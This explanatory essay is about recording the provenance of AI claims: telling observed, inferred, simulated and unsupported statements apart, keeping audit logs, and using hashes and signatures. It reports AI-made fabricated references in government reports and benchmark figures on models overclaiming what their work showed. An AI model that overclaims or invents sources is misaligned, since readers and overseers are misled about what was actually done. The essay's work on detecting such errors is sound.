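# Provenance and audit trails for AI claims: separating what was observed, inferred, simulated or merely plausible

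## What it means to record where an AI's claim came from

A claim's provenance consists of the inputs, steps, and people or programs that produced it. Laboratories, accountants and courts have long recorded provenance in notebooks, ledgers and chains of custody. AI systems create a new need for such records because their reports can present a laboratory reading, a deduction, a simulation result and a guess in the same confident prose. Recording provenance means keeping enough information with the text for a reader to tell these apart.

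A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, given all the text so far, and the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text. Outside data also enters as text. If the model writes a request to search a database, other software runs the search and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there. A figure in the final answer may be copied from the database result, or it may be a number that commonly appears in similar sentences, and the finished sentence can be identical in both cases.

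Training can teach a model to hedge where it is likely to be wrong, and such hedges carry some information. But the model generates phrases like "approximately" and "according to the records" just as it generates the claim itself, and it also generates the reply if a reader asks where it found a figure.

### An example: lead in a school's water

Suppose a school asks an AI agent about lead in its drinking water. (An agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions, such as searching or running code.) The agent answers, "Lead was 12 micrograms per litre on 3 March. The supply pipe is probably lead. Replacing it would bring the level to 3. Most families already use filters."

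Each sentence is a claim, meaning a single statement, taken from a longer output, that can be true or false. The agent read the figure 12 from a laboratory's database. It inferred the lead pipe from that reading and the building's age. The figure 3 came from a computer model of the school's plumbing, and the remark about filters had no identifiable source.

| Kind of claim | Definition | In the school's case | What a record could hold |
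|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Restates what an instrument, database query or other contact with the world returned in a recorded event | "Lead was 12 micrograms per litre on 3 March" | The query and the row it returned |
| Inferred | Follows from other claims by calculation, statistics or judgement | "The supply pipe is probably lead" | The reading, the building's age and the reasoning |
| Simulated | Concerns what a model of the world produced when it ran | "Replacing it would bring the level to 3" | The plumbing model, its version, its inputs and its output |
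| Reported | Comes from a document or person, whose own basis may be of any kind | None of the four; a reading copied from a newsletter would be one | The document and the passage |
| Merely plausible | Has no support in the record beyond the model having generated it | "Most families already use filters" | Nothing |

These kinds of claim differ in what a reader who doubts them can do next. The school can repeat the database query, dispute the inference about the pipe, or rerun the simulation with other inputs, but to check the claim about filters it would have to ask the families. The kinds do not rank claims by truth, since the merely plausible claim that most families use filters may well be true, and the observed result may be wrong because the laboratory mixed up two bottles. The simulated claim needs careful wording, because the run shows only that this plumbing model, with these inputs,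 gave 3, while the sentence the school reads is about its taps.

### Records, influence and support

A tool call is a request by the model that other software carries out. The school's agent made two relevant calls, the database query and the simulation run. If a program outside the model (a recorder) logs each call's time, inputs and result, the log can serve as an audit trail, which is a time-ordered record that an outsider can use to reconstruct and check what the system did.

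It matters that the program recording a claim's source is separate from the model making the claim. In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe a research assistant in which the application monitors the agent's actions and writes the log, and the agent has no tool that can write to it. They reason that a record the agent could write would not be evidence about the agent.

Even a full log doesn't establish whether a claim has support, meaning evidence that gives good reason to believe it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes what influenced an outcome from what supports it, which logs tend to mix. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. If a news story about lead pipes in another town had led the school's agent to run its simulation, the story would belong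 in the audit trail as a cause of the run, but it would not be evidence about the school's own pipe. The survey also notes that a correct final answer does not show which evidence, if any, supported it.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build two files that share a hash. If the laboratory hashes its result on 3 March and the school keeps the hash, the school can check a year later that the 12 has not become a 2. The hash has to be stored where people who can edit the record can't change it, because anyone who can alter both can compute a new hash to match the altered record.

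A digital signature ties a document to the holder of a key. The signer has a private key and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The private key must stay secret, because anyone who steals it can sign as its owner. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the document's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key produced the signature and that the document has not changed since. Connecting the key to a particular laboratory or company takes a further step, usually a certificate from a party that readers already trust.

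A receipt is a signed or hashed record of one tool call or of one link between a claim and its evidence. Receipts protect integrity, which means that recorded entries have not changed. They do not guarantee completeness, which means that the recorder captured every relevant event, because a log with a missing query can still have a valid signature. They also do not establish that a claim is true, because a false sentence can be hashed and signed too.

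### The history of a file and the history of a claim

Content provenance is the history of a file, including who or what made and edited it. The technical standard C2PA, for example, lets software attach a signed record of this history to an image or document. Readers cannot determine from this record alone whether the statements in the file are supported.

A valid signature on the school's report could establish that a named model wrote the text on 5 March and that nobody has edited it since, but the sentence about filters would still be a guess. A caretaker's handwritten note reading "12 µg/L, lab sample 3 March", with the sample number, would have no content provenance, yet its one claim would be much better supported. Labels disclosing that AI helped write a document have the same limit as the signature. They may make readers more careful in general, but they don't show them that the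 fourth sentence is the one to check.

### Fabricated references in official documents

References are an old way of linking a claim to its basis, but in 2025 and 2026 several public bodies published references that did not lead to any source.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has released its correspondence with the consultancy Deloitte, which it commissioned in December 2024 to review the system behind a welfare compliance scheme. In August 2025, a month after the final report, a journalist passed on a welfare academic's complaints. The report cited two works attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and Crawford confirmed that neither existed. An article credited to Carolyn Adams did not appear to exist either. The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title to support a principle of system design, though according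 to the complaint the article argues against excessive conditionality. Checking only whether the source is real would not catch that last error.

*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that Deloitte's work for Australia's employment department contained three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, and that the corrected version dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department objected that nobody had told it about the AI use, and asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back. Deloitte maintained that its findings stood.

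The list of corrections shows how easily one sort of provenance can be recorded without the other. Deloitte told the department that it had added a note to the methodology about the AI tools the department had approved for the technical work. The list has no entry for a similar note about the AI that had completed the citations.

News coverage of the refund gives a small example of a reported claim losing its basis. iAfrica reported that Deloitte had returned $290,000 of the $440,000 fee, but in the Associated Press story that Newsday (2025) carried, 290,000 is the US dollar value of the entire fee of 440,000 Australian dollars.

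South Africa's case went furthest. Its communications department published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026, and the government withdrew it on 26 April. Formal withdrawal followed in a Government Gazette dated 12 June, ITWeb (2026) reported. iAfrica, citing a letter from the civil rights group Article One, reports that at least six of the draft's 67 sources (9%) were false, while the law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the figure at no less than 10% of the references to academic sources. The minister, Solly Malatsi, said in Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) that "the most plausible explanation is that AI-generated citations were included without proper verification." His explanation is an inferred claim, which a log of how the drafters compiled the reference list could have replaced with an observed one.

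The third case is subtler and involves ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, checked two ENISA reports from autumn 2025. In one, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to Der Spiegel figures cited in heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. One dead link to a Microsoft page looked like a guess at the address, because it contained the name APT29 for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft itself calls Midnight Blizzard.

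ENISA took responsibility for "deficiencies" but gave a milder explanation, reported in dts Nachrichtenagentur's *EU-Cybersicherheitsbehörde produzierte in Berichten Fehler durch KI*. The agency said that staff had used AI for small editorial changes, that the tool had altered some valid links, and that the findings still held. If so, those footnotes once pointed to real pages, which is much less serious than Crawford's nonexistent books. Readers have little means of checking this. The corrected report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), ends with a change log whose two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, both read "References edited". For the other report, on public administration, ENISA (2025) posted a notice about "some broken links and typos".

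The threat report had a sensible system for separating kinds of claim, but it depended on footnote links that nobody had clicked. Its methodology section commits to citing primary sources in footnotes where possible, and it reserves graded terms of probability for the agency's own assessments, so that readers can distinguish them from what others reported.

ENISA adopted an AI policy in April 2026. The public version requires people to verify public reports, including their references and footnotes, before publication, and requires staff to keep their prompts for traceability where applicable (ENISA, 2026). The human check directly addresses errors in the report. The stored prompts would help less, because a prompt records what someone asked the tool to do, but not what the tool changed.

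### Overclaiming in K-Bench 01

Cases like these come to light when somebody happens to follow a footnote, so they don't show how often AI systems claim more than they have grounds for. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from August 2026, gives a rough idea. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues gave each of nine leading models the opening messages of 178 real sessions on a scientific AI service, with any attached files, for a total of 1,602 runs. Three AI judges each assessed every run using the final answer, a digest of every tool call and the files the run left behind, and could tag any of 16 kinds of failure.

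Overclaiming was the most common failure, found in 31.4% of the 4,806 assessments, followed by missing output files at 22.6%. Individual models' overclaiming rates ranged from 6.4% to 68.2% and did not follow general ability: two models with almost the same overall score had rates of 9.7% and 32.6%. All nine models scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy, with averages of 7.33 and 6.22 out of 10, so polished writing was a poor guide to the quality of the work. The judges had the digest and the files, so they could compare what a model claimed with what it had done, but someone who receives only the answer cannot.

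The 31.4% is a share of assessments, so it does not mean that nearly a third of the models' claims lacked support. It also depends heavily on the judges. In 54.4% of runs, at least one of the three judges tagged overclaiming, but all three did so in only 12.9%. No human scored any run, and one of the judges was also the tested model with the lowest overclaiming rate.

K-Dense, the company behind the study, also has an interest in the result. It runs K-Dense Web, the service that supplied the requests, and publishes K-Dense BYOK, a free research assistant whose developers cite the overclaiming figure as a reason for its observed log. The tested models ran without the service's own tools, so the rates do not describe the company's product. K-Dense plans to release the scores but is keeping the users' requests private, so outsiders will be able to check the arithmetic but not rerun the test.

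## Sorting claims by how they were produced

People were sorting statements by their basis long before AI systems wrote any. US intelligence analysts, curators of gene databases and philosophers in ancient India all developed systems for doing this. The systems differ mostly in how they classify statements that don't come from direct observation.

The intelligence rule makes the coarsest division. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress required standards for analysis, which became Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts to separate the information they worked from, their assumptions (suppositions that frame or support an argument) and their judgements (conclusions based on both). If an argument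 depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. For the school with lead in its water, "the supply pipe is probably lead" would be a judgement, and "buildings of this age usually have lead pipes" would be the assumption behind it. The rule counts both a satellite photograph and an informant's story as information, and a different standard covers their credibility.

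The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do, sorts claims more finely. Each entry links a gene to a function and carries a code for the supporting evidence. The Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts these codes into six groups: experiments, evolutionary trees, computation, statements by a paper's authors, judgements by a database curator, and automatic annotation. *A Literature Review of Gene Function Prediction by Modeling Gene Ontology* lists the author codes, which separate traceable from non-traceable statements. AI text could use the same distinction, since a phrase like "studies show" reports something without naming a source the reader can check.

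Nyaya, a school of Indian philosophy, had a list of valid sources of knowledge by about the second century CE. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) adapts the list to AI agents and gives each source its own check.

| Source of knowledge | What the agent's claim does | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (*pratyakṣa*) | Restates a tool's output | Compare it with the recorded output |
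| Inference (*anumāna*) | Draws a conclusion from tool data | Confirm that the premises are in the record |
| Comparison (*upamāna*) | Draws an analogy | Confirm that the comparison is valid |
| Testimony (*śabda*) | Cites an outside source | Confirm that the agent fetched the source |
| Absence (*abhāva*) | States that a search found nothing | Confirm that the tool returned nothing |
| Ungrounded | Has no evidence behind it | Flag it as impossible to verify |

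The first four come from the school's founding text, the *Nyāya Sūtras*, and later thinkers added absence. "Ungrounded" is Basu's own category. The original list covered only valid ways of knowing, so it had no equivalent. The check on inferences is fairly weak because it confirms that the premises exist, but not that the conclusion follows from them. Basu lists reasoning errors among the things his software, NabaOS, does not catch.

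None of these systems has a category for simulations. ICD 203 does not mention them, and the Gene Ontology's computational codes cover analyses of gene sequences and similar data. Basu's scheme would count both the plumbing model's predicted lead level of 3 and the laboratory's reading of 12 as perception, because a tool returned both numbers.

### How a claim is known and who asserted it

Gene Ontology codes classify some claims by their evidence and others mainly by who or what made them. If a curator assigns a function to a gene because its sequence resembles that of a known gene, the code is "Inferred from Sequence or structural Similarity". If software does so on much the same grounds and nobody reviews the result, the code is "Inferred from Electronic Annotation".

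The Biolink Model is a schema for biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases that store statements such as "metformin treats diabetes" as links between entries. It uses one field, knowledge_level, to record how a statement is known and another, agent_type, to record who or what produced it. Each field takes its value from a fixed list called an enum. The *Enum* page for knowledge_level lists six values.

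| knowledge_level | Definition |
|---|---|
| knowledge_assertion | A statement that an agent puts forward as true after assessing direct evidence; likely but not certain |
| logical_entailment | A conclusion that follows logically from established facts or assertions (a fingernail is part of a finger and a finger is part of a hand, so a fingernail is part of a hand) |
| prediction | A possible fact that someone or something reached by probabilistic reasoning from more indirect evidence |
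| statistical_association | A report that variables in a particular dataset are statistically associated |
| observation | A report, possibly with a count, that something occurred, without analysis or interpretation |
| not_provided | No level, usually because the available information does not reveal it |

The Biolink Model's *Enum* page for agent_type has eight.

| agent_type | Definition |
|---|---|
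| manual_agent | A person who interprets the evidence and makes the statement, perhaps with the help of computed results |
| automated_agent | Software that generates the statement, where people only designed and coded the method |
| data_analysis_pipeline | Software that analyses data and reports the direct results, without broader conclusions |
| computational_model | Software that generates statements, typically predictions, from coded rules or learned patterns |
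| text_mining_agent | Software that recognises concepts or relationships in text and encodes them |
| image_processing_agent | Software that derives statements from images, including any text in them |
| manual_validation_of_automated_agent | A person who reviews and approves a statement that software generated |
| not_provided | No type, usually because the available information does not reveal whether a person or software made the statement |

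A claim's knowledge level, such as observation or prediction, can vary separately from its agent type. A doctor and a machine learning model can both predict that a drug will help against a disease, and the same doctor can also make an observation.

A single field would lose information about text-mined claims. When a program extracts a statement from a paper, the agent type is text_mining_agent, even though a person wrote the original sentence. The knowledge level is usually not_provided, because such programs generally can't determine whether the author was asserting something, predicting it or merely reporting that it happened. It is useful to know both that software extracted the statement and that nobody has determined its basis, and the two problems call for different remedies. A related schema on the Biolink Model site blurs agent type and knowledge level again by defining a knowledge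 assertion as knowledge "asserted by a human expert", which leaves it unclear what to call the same assertion when a program makes it.

One extra processing step can change both fields. If software reports a correlation between a drug and a disease in hospital records, Biolink classifies the software as a data analysis pipeline and its output as a statistical association. If the developers add a rule that turns every strong correlation into "this drug treats this disease", Biolink classifies the software as a computational model and its output as a prediction. AI agents frequently take this step, often within one sentence.

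### Labelling a claim step by step

The following procedure labels each claim in an AI's answer as observed, inferred, simulated, reported or merely plausible. To use it, the labeller needs a log of what the AI did.

1. **Split the sentence into claims.** Each claim should be a single statement that could be false while the others are true. Descriptive phrases can hide claims: "the lead supply pipe" includes the claim that the pipe is lead.
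2. **Look for a recorded event that returned the claim's content.** The event has to be a contact with the world, such as a measurement or a query to a database of measurements. If there is one and the claim restates it correctly, the claim is observed.
3. **Look for premises and a rule.** If the record holds the premises and a calculation, statistical method or stated judgement that leads from them to the claim, the claim is inferred. The premises and the rule are claims too and need their own labels. If the rule is a model of the world that a computer ran, go on to step 4.
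4. **Look for a simulation run.** If a recorded run produced the result, the claim is simulated, and its wording should name the model.
5. **Look for a source.** If the record holds a document or message that makes the claim, the claim is reported.
6. **Otherwise, label the claim merely plausible.**

The school's reading of 12 stops at step 2, because the log contains the database query and the row it returned. (It can be hard to tell whether a processed reading still counts as a measurement.) The predicted level of 3 belongs at step 4, because it came from a plumbing model. It is easy to mislabel at step 2, since the log shows a tool returning that number.

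The claim about the lead pipe reaches step 3. Its recorded premises are the reading and the building's age, and the rule connecting them to the claim is that buildings of this age usually have lead pipes. If the agent never looked that rule up, the rule is merely plausible, and a reader should see this next to the inference. The claim that most families use filters matches none of the steps. If the agent had read a survey of parents, the claim would have stopped at step 5.

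Sentences that mix several kinds of claim need more care. Thompson, Nawaz and colleagues (2011) labelled 36,858 statements in 1,000 biology abstracts. Their paper, *Enriching a biomedical event corpus with meta-knowledge annotation*, gives an example of a sentence that contains an experimental method, a general fact and a speculation. A scheme with one label per sentence would probably record only the speculation.

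Suppose the school's agent writes, "The lead supply pipe caused the reading of 12 on 3 March, the highest in the school's records, and the water company says it will replace the pipe by June." This sentence contains five claims.

| Claim | Label | What the labeller should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Lead was 12 micrograms per litre on 3 March | Observed | The database row |
| No other reading in the school's records is higher | Inferred | A query that covered all the years, and the comparison |
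| The supply pipe is lead | Inferred | The same premises and rule as before; the word "probably" has disappeared |
| The pipe caused the reading | Inferred or merely plausible | Evidence about the cause, such as a sample from upstream of the pipe |
| The water company says it will replace the pipe by June | Reported or merely plausible | A letter or web page from the company |

The last claim is about what the company says. "The pipe will be replaced by June" would be a different claim, which the letter would support less well.

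A labeller who sees only the sentence containing a claim will often miss the evidence for it, even in careful scientific writing. *ECO-CollecTF* (Hobbs, Goralski and colleagues, 2021) reports on 182 claims, which were all those an expert marked as having stated evidence in the results sections of 12 biology papers. Only 94 had their evidence in the same sentence. Allowing two neighbouring sentences raised the number to 143.

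### Claims of absence

Step 2 is hard to apply to "No records were found", because it looks for an event that returned the claim's content, and this event returned nothing. Basu's check tests whether the tool's result was empty, so it can catch an agent that reports finding nothing when its search returned three records. But a search can return nothing even when records exist, because the school name was misspelled, the date was in the wrong format or the account lacked permission to see the files.

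It helps to split the statement in two. "The search returned no records" is observed, while "there are no records" is inferred, partly from the premise that the search would have found any that existed. The strength of that premise matters a lot. Suppose there is an even chance that the school had an earlier lead test on file. If the search finds 90% of such files, an empty result still leaves a 9% chance that one exists. If it finds only half of them, the chance is 33%.

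The record needs the exact query, the database and the period it covered. Running the same query for an entry known to exist is an easy further check.

The Gene Ontology marks two kinds of absence separately. *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations* (Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz, 2012) explains that a NOT qualifier on an entry means that evidence indicates the gene lacks the function. The code ND means that no biological data are available. In the school's case, a summary could reduce both "tests before 2020 found no lead" and "we have no tests from before 2020" to "no record of lead before 2020".

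### Origin and confidence

The labels do not rank claims by how likely they are to be true, so an observed claim can be less certain than an inferred one. For example, a reading from a sensor that is right 90% of the time is an observed claim. A conclusion that follows logically from two premises, each 99% certain, is an inferred claim, but it is at least 98% certain because the chance that either premise is wrong is at most 2%.

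The sensor's reading may deserve even less than 90% confidence. Suppose it tests for lead above the legal limit, errs 10% of the time on both safe and unsafe water, and checks 100 taps, 10 of which are unsafe. On average it will correctly flag 9 unsafe taps and wrongly flag 9 of the 90 safe ones, so half of its warnings will be false, even though every warning is an observed claim.

An older version of Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* says that the codes are "not statements of the quality of the annotation". Many researchers have still used them that way, giving electronic annotations less weight or leaving them out. Škunca and colleagues tested this practice by comparing the database's January 2008 and January 2011 releases. They took the older annotations that had been confirmed, contradicted or removed between the two releases and calculated what share new experiments had confirmed.

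The average share was 0.52 for electronic annotations and 0.33 for those curators made without direct experimental evidence. The curators' low figure came mainly from one code, for reviewed computational analyses. The database had removed many mouse annotations with that code because of doubts about some of the papers behind them. Without that code, the curators' average was 0.58. One group of papers reversed the ranking, so the codes were a poor guide to reliability here. The measure is also rough, since it counts every removed annotation as an error.

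Claims also differ in how sure the author sounds. Thompson and colleagues labelled this certainty separately from the type of knowledge. Of the statements that reported an analysis, 54.7% showed no doubt, 33.7% slight doubt and 11.6% considerable doubt.

ICD 203 separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement, though people often call both "confidence". An analyst could consider an event very likely on thin evidence. The directive prescribes terms for likelihood, such as "likely" for 55–80%, and a statement of likelihood must not appear in the same sentence as a statement of confidence. According to NIU, the US National Intelligence University, the distinction has been hard to apply because the directive did not define levels of confidence and agencies used the term inconsistently. Biolink has a similar difficulty, because "level" can refer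 to how strong a statement is or to how general it is, according to the Biolink Model's *Slot* page for knowledge_level.

Some recent designs for AI systems do not let confidence change a claim's recorded origin. *PAGR* (2026), a framework for retrieving facts, labels each statement as base, derived or hypothesis, and no score or assertion by a language model can promote a hypothesis. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) defines nine roles for what an agent keeps in memory, including observed event, attributed report, model prior (something the model produced from its training) and hypothesis. A model prior can become a hypothesis, but never an observation or a report. A user's authenticated message can support the claim that the user said it, but it does not count as an observation of what the message describes.

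He and Yu tested their rules on 24 hand-written cases. The rules blocked all 19 unsafe statements and passed the five supported ones, while a simpler rule based on source tags let 18 of the 19 through. The test shows the coded rules work as intended. It did not involve a language model, so it did not measure how well a system would extract and label claims from real text.

### How well people agree on labels

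If two careful people give the same claim different labels, the label partly reflects who applied it. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Thompson and colleagues report kappas of 0.84 to 0.93 for two annotators, who had a 66-page manual and weekly feedback during training. Basu reports an average of 0.87 for three annotators of agent answers. Both tasks were easier than labelling an AI's report in practice. Basu's team had written the test cases and planted the errors. Thompson's annotators could go by the wording, since every statement in the analysis category had a cue such as "suggest" or "therefore". Those labels describe how authors present a claim, and readers can't rely on how a claim is presented in AI text.

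Agreement falls when people have to judge the evidence. In Hobbs and colleagues' study, curators had a kappa of 0.69 on whether a sentence made a claim from stated evidence, which the paper calls a subjective decision. The score was 0.55 when the measure also included which evidence term they chose. That score is low partly because of the measure itself, since simulated curators who agreed perfectly would have scored only 0.63.

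The hardest test is probably *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), in which 15 people graded 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems against the ICD 203 standards. The raters had experience marking essays but were not intelligence analysts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of a single rater's total score was 0.366, which is conventionally considered poor. Averaging the scores of three raters raised it to 0.608, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.897. The total covers eight criteria, only one of which is separating information from judgement, but a single rater's reliability was also poor to fair on the individual criteria.

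The objection that labels look more exact than they are has some force. One of Marcoci and colleagues' raters complained that the scoring "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the author had done it badly. An AI system that printed "observed" or "inferred" beside each sentence could likewise earn trust even if the labels were wrong. Even established categories change. The Gene Ontology's older guide lists "Inferred from Biological aspect of Ancestor" under sequence similarity, and the newer one puts it in a separate group for evolutionary evidence, though nothing about the genes has changed.

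A log makes labelling less subjective, because software can check whether a query returned 12. Labellers must still judge whether the building's age is a good reason to suspect a lead pipe, so for important claims a second and third labeller are worth the extra effort.

Labellers also need a label for undecided claims, such as Biolink's not_provided. It should stay distinct from "merely plausible", which means someone searched the record for support and found none. If the log is missing or nobody has looked, the right label is "not determined".

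## Telling measurement apart from reconstruction and simulation

Most instrument readings have gone through some calculation before anyone sees them. Wind carries some rain past a gauge, so meteorologists correct the raw reading with an equation for the loss at each wind speed. They often calculate relative humidity from two temperatures and a pressure. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker gives both examples in *Reanalyses and Observations* (2016) and notes that, on some accounts, virtually all scientific measurement involves inference of this kind.

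Almost every reading has been processed by some model, so "observed" has to include some processed readings. It shouldn't include all of them, because AI software can sharpen a scan or complete a weather map by adding values that nobody measured, in the same format as the measured ones. A useful test is how much of the result the data determine, which can be calculated exactly in simple cases.

### The measured and unmeasured parts of a reconstruction

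Suppose a laboratory takes a litre of water from each of two taps, pours both into one bottle and finds 10 micrograms of lead in the mixture. Software then estimates that 7 micrograms came from the first tap and 3 from the second.

Write the true amounts as x = (x₁, x₂). The measurement adds them together, so

y = Hx, where H = (1 1) and y = 10.

H is the forward model, which gives the measurement that any pair of amounts would produce. One total can't determine two amounts, so H has no ordinary inverse. Its pseudo-inverse, H⁺, gives the pair with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data. Here H⁺ divides the total equally, so H⁺y = (5, 5).

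Any estimate x̂ then splits into two parts:

x̂ = H⁺Hx̂ + (I − H⁺H)x̂

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a pair unchanged. For the estimate (7, 3), the calculation goes as follows.

1. Apply H to get the total, 7 + 3 = 10.
2. Apply H⁺ to the total to get (5, 5), the measured component.
3. Subtract this from the estimate to get (2, −2), the unmeasured or null component.

The null component adds up to zero, so it doesn't affect the measurement. The software supplied it from prior assumptions, such as that older taps release more lead. A null component of (−4, 4) would have given an estimate of 1 and 9, which fits the data equally well.

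The data determine only the total, and the measured component, (5, 5), is that total written as a pair. It does not mean that each tap gave 5 micrograms. Anyone who reported 5 and 5 as the two taps' results would also be assuming that the taps are equal.

The data determine the measured component only if the estimate reproduces the data. If the software had returned 8 and 4, the measured component would be (6, 6), which contradicts the laboratory's total. Anyone who has the data can catch this error, but checking the null component, (2, −2), requires testing one tap separately. If the taps really gave 2 and 8, the true null component was (−3, 3), and the software's estimate was off by 5 micrograms for each tap.

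*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) used this split to define hallucinations in medical images. An MRI scanner can save time by collecting only part of the usual data, but software must then fill in the rest from assumptions about what such images look like. Bhadra and colleagues simulated a scanner that collected a third of the data, and trained a neural network on 2,500 adult brain images to fill in what was missing. They tested it on 69 adult images and 69 images from a dataset of children who had had epilepsy surgery.

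They scored only the areas where the unmeasured component contained sizeable false structures, on a scale where 1 means identical to the true image. The network's median score was 0.84 for the adults and 0.75 for the children. Two methods that used no training images scored 0.71 and 0.73 for the adults, and 0.73 and 0.76 for the children. The network had a clear advantage on adult images, the kind it was trained on, and almost none on the children's. The comparison is rough because the scored areas differed between methods.

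The measured component can also be wrong. In one of the adult images, all three methods produced the same false structure, which came from noise in the simulated data rather than from assumptions.

Real scans have similar problems. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of a deep learning method for faster MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the sequences, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. In two patients, some of these artefacts could have been mistaken for signs of disease, and ruling out lesions required other scans of the same patients.

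Developers can build the split into the software. *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (2026) describes networks that can change only the null component. Such a network could turn (5, 5) into (7, 3), but not into (8, 4). Its output can't contradict the data, but what it adds may still be false.

An honest report on the taps would label "the two taps gave 10 micrograms between them" as observed and "the software attributes 7 of the 10 micrograms to the first tap" as simulated.

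### Noise and nonlinear instruments

Noise makes the two components harder to separate. An instrument may register a feature so weakly that a little noise would change the estimate a lot. Such features count as unmeasured under Bhadra and colleagues' definition, so somebody has to choose how much instability is too much, and the record should include that choice.

When the data are noisy, an estimate also doesn't have to match them exactly. If the laboratory's total could be off by up to 1 microgram, an estimate of 7.5 and 3 micrograms is compatible with it, but an estimate of 8 and 4 is not.

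Nonlinear instruments are harder to handle because subtraction no longer separates the measured part from the rest. If an instrument returns the square of a quantity, a reading of 9 could come from 3 or −3, but their average, 0, would have given a reading of 0.

Iagaru and colleagues therefore work with the feasible set, which contains every realistic answer whose predicted measurement agrees with the actual one to within the noise. The set's diameter, the largest distance between any two of its members, measures how much the data leave undetermined. For the taps, ignoring noise, the feasible set runs from (0, 10) to (10, 0), since amounts of lead can't be negative. Even with better software, any single answer will be wrong by at least 5 micrograms per tap for some possible pair of true amounts.

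Iagaru and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a method always fits the data and gives nearly the same answer each time, then for some true objects it will add false details almost half as large as the feasible set's diameter. Removing this limit takes more measurements or good grounds for ruling out some of the possibilities; better software isn't enough.

A program can estimate the diameter by searching a collection of known examples for those that fit the measurement, then finding the distance between the two that are furthest apart. Bhadra and colleagues' check on the null component is hard to use in practice because it requires knowing the true object, but this method does not. But the estimate tends to be too low because a finite collection leaves out some possibilities. For example, an estimate from a collection of adult brains would give little warning about the children's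 scans.

### Weather reanalysis

An agent asked for the temperature in a valley on a day in 1975 may well query a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather on a regular grid. ERA5, a widely used reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), begins in 1940 and has a grid spacing of 31 km.

To produce a reanalysis, a weather model forecasts the atmosphere a short time ahead. The system adjusts this forecast to fit the observations and starts the next forecast from the result. In a simplified example, the forecast for one grid point is 14°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer there reads 12°C with a typical error of 1°C. Weighting each value by the inverse of its squared error gives 12.4°C. At a grid point far from any observations, the value would stay close to the forecast. A query returns the values for both grid points in the same format, so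 an agent could easily label both as observed.

Parker asks what distinguishes reanalyses from observations. Both can involve calculation, as the rain gauge does, so that can't be the difference. Unlike ordinary observations, reanalyses rely on forecasts, but Parker argues that this matters only if it makes the results less accurate. Reanalyses also have to fill in what the data leave undetermined, like the division of lead between the taps. But some standard records of surface temperature do this too, by interpolating between distant stations, and nobody objects to calling them observational.

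Parker thinks the important difference is that people often know much less about a reanalysis's errors than about a thermometer's. A manufacturer can check a thermometer against a reference standard and state its accuracy, for example ±0.15°C. Reanalyses are needed because no accurate record of the whole atmosphere exists, so there is no such record to check them against. Many came with no uncertainty estimates. The Twentieth Century Reanalysis, which covers 1871 to 2011, included them and agreed fairly well with thermometer records it had not used, but the differences were somewhat larger than its stated uncertainties allowed.

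Hoffman, Privé and Bourassa (2017), in *Comments on "Reanalyses and Observations"*, agreed with Parker on almost everything but thought it unhelpful to treat all these data as the same in nature. In their analogy, a direct measurement is like a fossil, a satellite estimate that also uses prior information is like a museum skeleton with some reconstructed bones, and a reanalysis is more like a computer animation of the dinosaur.

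Hoffman and colleagues are concerned partly about scale, because a reanalysis smooths out anything too small for its grid. Studies they cite found that reanalyses detected only about half of observed polar lows, which are small hurricane-like storms, so finding none in a reanalysis is weak evidence that none occurred. They also doubt that one published error figure would suit everyone, since a wind farm developer and a climate modeller need different things from the same wind data.

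I think a record should cover both sides' points by stating the kind of data and what is known about its errors for the purpose at hand.

ERA5 partly addresses Parker's complaint. According to ECMWF's *Newsletter #188*, ERA5's uncertainty estimates come from ten parallel runs on a coarser grid, and its successor, ERA6, will have eleven on a finer one. Differences between the runs show where the result is uncertain. But an error in the weather model could affect every run in the same way, and the runs would then agree on a wrong value.

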